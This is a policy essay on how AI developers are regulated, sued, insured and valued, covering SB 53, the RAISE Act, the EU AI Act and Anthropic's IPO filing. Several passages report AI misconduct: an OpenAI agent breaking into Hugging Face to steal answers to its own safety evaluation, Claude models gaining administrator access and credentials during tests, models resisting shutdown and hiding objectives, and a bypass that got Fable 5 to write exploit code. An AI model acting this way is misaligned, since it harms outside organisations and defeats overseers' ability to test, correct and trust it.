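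The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The company chooses its own approach, so a developer that hardly used outside evaluators could probably comply by stating that in its framework.

With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, including those it hasn't released.

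California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law probably added little to their spending at first. But the attorney general can now sue a large developer that misstates its risks, fails to report an incident or ignores its own framework. The penalty for ignoring a framework gives companies a reason to promise less in it. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

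In an early test of this part of the law, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The group argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than choose a voluntary plan and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

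### Incidents and whistleblowers

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

California's reporting requirement could miss incidents like OpenAI's at Hugging Face. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that its agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems over several days, taking more than 17,000 actions, to steal the answers to its own safety evaluation. An intrusion like this injures nobody and is unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage, so California would require a report only if the model had also deceived OpenAI to get around the company's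 controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to manage these risks. They may report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

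Whistleblowers can achieve a lot when they approach an authority with the power to act, as the engineers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant did. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a fine but not stop a training run.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues reviewed California's SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, a year after the law passed. They support its basic approach, in which companies design their own risk management and the government verifies their claims, but they think California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. Verification is the weaker half so far, because SB 53 itself gives no official the right to test a model or inspect a laboratory.

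### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments removed that ban. The amended law closely follows SB 53, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.

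Some differences remain. Developers will have to report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, charge large developers for its running costs and write further rules, which may include extra reporting duties. The Act has no whistleblower protection of its own.

Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact details, not whether the model is safe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

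Both state laws may be short-lived. Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer of any such model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

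A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how to do this. A company that signs it must write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each model. In the report, the company must justify its conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

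These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine the developer. It can also order the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission therefore has the inspection powers that California lacks. But unlike an aircraft maker, which must wait for the FAA's approval, a developer can start selling a model without the Commission's, so a bad model could be on sale for some time before the Commission acts.

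### What the fines amount to

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a figure OpenAI passed in 2025, California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.01% of annual revenue, or about 53 minutes' worth. New York's maximum for a repeat violation is 0.03%, or just over two and a half hours' worth. The EU's maximum is 3%, or $300 million, which is 11 days' worth.

A developer could owe more to either state if a court counted several violations, but legislators deliberately kept the amounts low. California cut its maximum from $10 million during the bill's passage. New York originally set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for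 later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. The bill also required annual independent audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Being unable to sell a model can cost far more than a state fine. If one model brings in a tenth of the same developer's revenue, each day off the market costs up to $2.7 million, though the loss would be smaller if customers switched to the company's older models.

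### The federal order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered". Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) of the order states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing or prior approval (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

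A week later Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

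Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was minor and that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Roytburg reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026) that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

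Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and significant computing power for the government's testing and research. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, after 19 days.

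The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule on military intelligence users from particular countries, then applied it to all foreign nationals. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable users see the model's answers, not its weights. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. But export rules do not treat sharing a compiled program as releasing its source code, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. A lawsuit was filed on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

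### Is this licensing?

OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but officials asked for a limited one. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

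Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing. No single step created the system, but officials now set the standard, influence who gets early access and decide when the public may have a model. In his view, the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat, so a company's later consent is voluntary in name only. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, had predicted the same result when Trump signed the order.

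The administration can cite section 3(c) and OpenAI's agreement to its request. The Commerce Department also acted under export law, not the order, and only after Anthropic had released its models. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Just Security, a site on law and national security, argues that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing without a statute behind it. But a developer losing revenue every day may prefer negotiating to waiting for a court ruling.

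Conner is right about the practical effect, since officials delayed two companies' products in a month. But under a normal licensing system, applicants also know what they must show. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and refused to publish it. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare).

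Officials have been just as vague about incidents. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, but it didn't specify the consequences. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough to support such a threat. The Federal Trade Commission's own investigations of AI companies have a stronger legal basis because they rely on established consumer-protection powers.

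### Evidence about alignment

California and New York come close to asking developers about alignment in a few parts of their laws. Both states treat a model's escape from control as a catastrophic risk, and both require developers to describe how they handle models that might get around oversight. Neither state sets a test that a model must pass or a result it must achieve. A developer could report that its model often deceived testers and release it anyway, if its own framework allowed this.

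The EU's Code goes further by requiring every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control. The model tendencies it lists as relevant include misalignment with human intentions and harmful resistance to having goals changed. The developer must then make an argument, similar to a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer chooses its own criteria for "acceptable", but the AI Office can question the argument and evaluate the model.

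In practice, federal controls have mostly concerned hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in focus from alignment with human values, which was a concern of the Biden administration's rescinded order, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic improved a misuse filter, but that filter provides no evidence about what the model itself would try to do.

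The federal government's intervention therefore had the most visible effect on a developer's spending, but it affected spending on a type of safeguard that Anthropic was already paying for. The company had doubled the number of people working on that type of safeguard in the month before the launch.

### The case against stricter rules

Opponents of stricter rules can argue that nobody yet knows what to require. An early draft of SB 53 required independent audits but delayed them until 2030 because AI auditing was still a new industry, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law dropped the audit requirement. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave the public exposed.

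Even deciding which models to regulate is hard. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that a computing-power threshold is only a rough screen, because more efficient training can produce a dangerous model that falls below it.

The Fable 5 episode supports this objection, since the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. But immature methods are a better argument against fixed tests than against inspection, because an official with access to a model could learn which tests work.

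Strict rules may also favour the companies that help write them. Anthropic is drafting its scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some contributors to the Carnegie review have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports. They bring scarce expertise, as Boeing's employees did when they reviewed certification work for the FAA, but they may come to share the industry's assumptions. However, the $500 million revenue threshold exempts small competitors from most of the paperwork.

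Politicians can also misuse the power to approve a release. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue could demand concessions, including limits on the content a model produces. These deals are harder to detect when the rules are secret.

RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, expects release limits and export controls to slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals sell abroad. This is a reasonable worry about orders like the one in June, which barred foreign customers and gave them a reason to find another supplier. It applies less to disclosure laws, which cost a large developer little. The EU's rules also apply to any company that sells a covered model in Europe, including a Chinese one.

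## Lawsuits and insurance for AI developers

California and New York can fine a developer for breaking their disclosure laws, but the fines don't compensate people harmed by a model. Those people have to sue, mostly under laws much older than AI. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and nine American states had also sued it.

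### Suicide, delusion and violence

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says the complaint alleges that the GPT-4o model validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The parents also claim negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

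OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

In February 2026 a California court brought the Raine case and eleven others together in San Francisco. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the cases. Five concern deaths, three of them of adults.

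Other suits concern harm to people who never used the chatbot. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued OpenAI, which replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The rulings in San Francisco and in the federal case settled where and when courts will hear the claims, but not whether ChatGPT was defective.

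On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. It has since added parental controls and reminders to take a break, and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the campaign group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

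The lawsuits probably hastened these changes, though bad publicity and official investigations also created pressure to make them. The new features are safety measures rather than assurance, and most of them protect teenagers, although most of the people who died in the San Francisco cases were adults.

### Nine states and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. All nine rely on consumer-protection law, which forbids companies from misleading customers about their products. A state generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can instead compare what OpenAI told the public about safety with what the company knew.

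Similar suits have already been expensive for Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had said its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every state, agreeing to terms worth up to $18 billion and to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

Besides child-safety measures, some of the states suing OpenAI have asked courts to restrict its work on self-improving models unless it can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that the state asked on 28 September for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building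 new models without independent guardrails. The request cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into other organisations' servers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

An order like this would give OpenAI a stronger reason to produce evidence of alignment than any state disclosure law does. But the judge would have to decide how much evidence was enough when there is no accepted specification of aligned behaviour. Courts are also reluctant to stop a business's main activity before a trial, so an order for outside testing seems more likely than a halt to development.

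Consumer-protection law has another weakness as a source of assurance. It penalizes false safety claims, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by claiming less about safety, which is cheaper than reducing that risk through more testing.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic on similar grounds. It demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models, but the FTC was still gathering evidence.

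The FTC often settles such cases by requiring years of outside assessment. Its 2012 settlement with Facebook required an independent review of the company's privacy practices every two years for 20 years. Facebook broke the agreement despite these reviews and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019.

### What a claimant must prove

Private claimants have a harder task than the states. Under American negligence law, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. They would not have to prove carelessness under strict product liability, but courts have usually treated software as a service, not a product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung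 (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but judges rarely add new activities to this category.

Causation becomes harder to prove when somebody else acts between the developer and the victim. If a criminal uses a model to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved. If she does find out and sues, the developer can blame the criminal. Courts tend to accept this defence when the developer could not have foreseen the misuse.

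Developers have published warnings about how criminals might use their models, which makes it harder for them to argue that they could not have foreseen such misuse. A claimant can quote a company's safety framework to show that the company foresaw the danger. A court may still reject the claim, because some courts have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse.

A business that deploys a developer's model is another possible defendant. If a bank's AI agent sends money to the wrong account, the developer can blame the bank's instructions and the bank can blame the model. Eastland reports that few precedents settle who should pay. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the main hacking law. Techdirt commented that it is hard to work out which person.

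Causation is simpler when a model escapes from its developer's own tests. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical program that escaped a company's test environment and damaged computers around the world. Two years later, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI would struggle to blame a customer, because no customer had given the agent instructions. But if a breach causes little measurable loss, the victim can recover little in damages, however careless the developer was.

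The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to lead White House policy on AI, argue that it would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. That position is hard to reconcile with giving developers immunity from lawsuits, which would remove the main pressure the administration wants to use.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one, but they want both, partly because liability can adapt to new technology case by case. The two also work better together than the administration's argument implies. Courts treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so negligence is harder to prove when the government writes no rules.

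### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union is making some of these claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents and will presume a defect if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. A company also can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party contributed to the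 harm, which would weaken the defence OpenAI has used in the Florida shooting case.

These rules give a developer a reason to keep good records of its testing, which it may need to rebut a presumption. But individuals can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Businesses cannot claim for their losses, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face.

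A developer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has ruled out this defence. The defence depends on the state of scientific knowledge rather than on what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing by avoiding research that others have done. But the defence might excuse a kind of misalignment that no existing test could detect.

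### Can the developer pay?

A claimant who wins may find little left to collect. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, was once worth over $1 billion. It faced suits over the deaths of children who had used it. Megan Garcia filed one in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 and agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026.

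Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, about 3% of the company's former value, and the sale still needed court approval. A buyer in such a sale usually takes the business without its old debts. People with unpaid claims then share what is left with other creditors, and the service can continue under its new owner even if they receive very little.

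Frontier developers are far richer. Trout tested whether they could pay a judgment of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurance could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily, with net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions. Trout was less sure about the newer companies, but their finances have changed a lot since he wrote in 2025.

| Developer | Trout's figures | Figures for February 2026 |
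|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion; lost about $5 billion in 2024 | Valued at $730 billion before $110 billion of new investment |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion; annualised revenue of about $2 billion | Valued at $380 billion, including $30 billion of new investment; annualised revenue of $14 billion |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion | Merged with SpaceX in a deal that valued it at $250 billion |

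The later figures come from the companies' funding announcements and press reports of the merger. OpenAI and Anthropic each raised more than $20 billion in one round, and Anthropic has since gone public, giving it another way to raise money. Both could now probably survive a $20 billion judgment. But they raise this money to spend on computing, and some of the investment in OpenAI was conditional. Trout points out that an accident might also scare off investors when the company needed them most.

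Passing the test does not mean a developer could pay for a catastrophe, which could do far more than $20 billion of damage.

### Racing and shared reputation

Trout had expected that developers take too little care mainly because they couldn't pay for accidents, but he changed his mind. He now thinks Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because they believe that winning the race to build more capable AI matters far more.

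That thought experiment rests only on intuition, but Trout has other evidence. He cites reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, or finishing them after release. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. OpenAI's complaint that its 2026 pause hurt it competitively also fits his view, though the company did pause.

Shared reputation adds to the problem, as it did for nuclear operators, because a careless developer's rivals would suffer much of the damage from a disaster. A disaster could happen even if every developer had good intentions. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 23%.

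Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and his conclusion supports compulsory cover against catastrophes. He states that his employer did not fund the research. He also finds little reason for the government to intervene in insurance for ordinary AI accidents, the market that companies like his employer already serve. His ranking of the causes is plausible, but nobody has measured how much each one affects what developers spend.

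### Insurers leave AI out

Most business insurance was not written with AI in mind. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most familiar AI accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. When a policy is unclear, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

Insurers have begun to close that gap by excluding AI explicitly. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS, warns that businesses without cover will hesitate to use AI, and proposes four government measures to build an insurance market that encourages adoption.

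Allen is concerned about adoption, but the effect on how careful developers are is less clear. Losing insurance removes a developer's moral hazard, but it also means no insurer inspects the company or charges it more for taking risks.

Catastrophes were largely uninsured even before the new exclusions. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also cap the total payment for each event, so a company with a limit of $5 million per claim that faced 50 lawsuits over one data breach would receive $5 million, not $250 million.

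Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers are able to cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. But its insurance has already failed to cover the full cost of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

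### Doubts from cyber insurance

Even a willing insurer may not know which precautions to demand. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) base this warning on cyber insurance. Its supporters hoped insurers would push clients towards better security, but insurers struggled to learn which measures worked because attackers kept changing their methods, which made past claims a poor guide to future ones. AI models also change quickly, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on.

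Liability can also make accidents harder to learn from. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), including lawyers, insurers and data breach investigators. Lawyers often took charge after a breach and discouraged investigators from writing down their findings, because a claimant might use them in court. As a result, insurers learned less about what had gone wrong.

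Florida is now citing security incidents against OpenAI, which gives AI developers a similar reason for caution. The nuclear industry avoided some of this problem because its insurer could see confidential inspection grades. Trout accepts that ordinary insurers might do little to improve safety, and wants a specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers.

### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

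Liability has worked best against harms that happen often. ChatGPT saves its conversations, so a family can show a court the messages it sent their child. Each new case adds evidence and publicity, and OpenAI can respond with features that cost little compared with its revenue.

Developers' new wealth makes victims' chance of winning a lawsuit over a catastrophe more important. In the earlier worked example, a firm with $20 billion to lose declined a $1 billion programme that cut the chance of a $500 billion accident from 1% to 0.1%. For a firm worth $380 billion, as Anthropic was in February 2026, the same programme would save the owners about $3.4 billion in expected losses if victims were certain to win. It would pay for itself if the victims' chance of winning was above about 29%.

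Nobody knows whether the real chance is that high. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" damages unfair. Claims can take years to reach a judgment, and most settle first, so developers have few rulings to help them estimate their risk. The calculation also leaves out the race, which could lead a developer to decline the programme even when the expected damages exceed the cost.

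## Customers, investors, staff and public opinion at AI developers

A developer can lose money over safety without losing a lawsuit if customers leave, investors pay less for its shares or researchers resign. Anthropic has a lot to lose this way because it presents itself as the careful developer. When it prepared to sell shares to the public in late 2026, it had to tell prospective investors about its dangers.

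### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that some of its own staff share this concern.

Some of the warnings bear directly on assurance. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, as a result, the company's ability to measure how aligned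 its models are "may decline". *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" and that people have already got past them.

Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, which may conflict with its safety practices. It warns that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, it told investors that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later it unilaterally delayed training its next model, so the prospectus was a poor guide to what the company would do.

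Anthropic's IPO filing also describes the company's safety positions as a risk. They could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Officials might investigate Anthropic, enforce rules against it that they don't enforce against rivals, or treat it worse in decisions about government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic expects to continue its advocacy anyway.

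### What a risk disclosure requires

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the material risks in a filing. If the filing contains a material falsehood or omission, buyers can sue the company without proving intent to mislead. They can recover at most the offering price of the shares. For Anthropic's offering, that limit is about $81 billion, roughly 80,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, though investors could claim only for losses that the misstatement caused.

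A company also can't present something as a possibility after it has happened. Facebook's shareholders sued because the company had described misuse of users' data as hypothetical when it already knew of a case, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let that claim proceed. This restriction probably helps explain why Anthropic reports in its prospectus that its models have broken into outside systems and resisted being shut down.

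Securities law doesn't require a company to reduce the risks it discloses. If Anthropic says plainly that its models might escape its control, it has done its duty to investors. The State of AI, an online publication, points out that talking about existential risk used to have few drawbacks for Anthropic and helped its brand. In a prospectus, the company is legally liable for such statements, but only for their accuracy.

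Anthropic's IPO filing describes harm to outsiders as a possible cost to the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. He found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of human skills.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. Public investors have little say in how the company is run, because the founders hold a special class of shares, which Mowshowitz expects will keep them largely in charge indefinitely. Investors who want the company to spend more or less on assurance can therefore do little except sell their shares.

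### The commercial effect of the testing incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet. Mills reports that in one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions by their own models, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

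Anthropic made all of its disclosures in the third quarter. Its revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to several unpopular models, data retention problems with Fable, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and possibly a seasonal dip. He doesn't mention the break-ins. OpenAI did better than Anthropic that quarter even though its own agent had broken into Hugging Face, so customers were probably comparing products rather than safety records. Customers who did care about the incidents would also have struggled to find a leading developer that hadn't had one.

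Investors were no harsher on Anthropic. They valued it at $965 billion in a private funding round in May. On 18 November it priced its IPO at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). This valued the company at $1.5 trillion, 55% more than in May. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the IPO raised over $81 billion, the most any company had raised by going public.

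AI shares in general were falling at the time. The Nasdaq index lost 5.5% on 5 November, and Reuters linked the drop to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and the politics of data centres. Safety incidents were not among the reasons it gave, and Anthropic still got its high price. The break-ins could still have lowered that price modestly without anyone noticing, because nobody can tell what the shares would have sold for without them. Even a 3% reduction on $1.5 trillion would be $45 billion.

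The organisations that Claude broke into during a test were bystanders, unlike the owners of faulty Pentiums, who could return them to Intel. The finding that investors hardly punish firms for environmental violations suggests that they would also react little to harm to bystanders.

### What business customers ask for

Anthropic's largest customers, acting together, could demand evidence from it much as the Paris metro operator did from Matra. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the top five provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about 5% each on average. Many customers pay by usage and have made no commitment beyond the current year, while Anthropic must make minimum payments for computing for years.

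Business buyers' contracts typically specify whether the developer may train on the buyer's data, how long it keeps that data, and who pays if the model's output infringes a copyright. Buyers also often want a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines the supplier's controls over security and confidentiality, or a certificate under ISO 27001, a standard for information security.

The certification that comes closest to covering alignment is for ISO 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. Anthropic obtained it in January 2025. Auditors check that the company has procedures for assessing the risks of its AI and follows them. But the standard doesn't require a model to pass any test, so a bank couldn't tell from the certificate whether Claude behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored.

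A single customer has little reason to investigate for itself whether a model is aligned. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. A serious alignment investigation could cost more than the smaller contracts, and a customer can protect itself more cheaply by limiting what the model may access.

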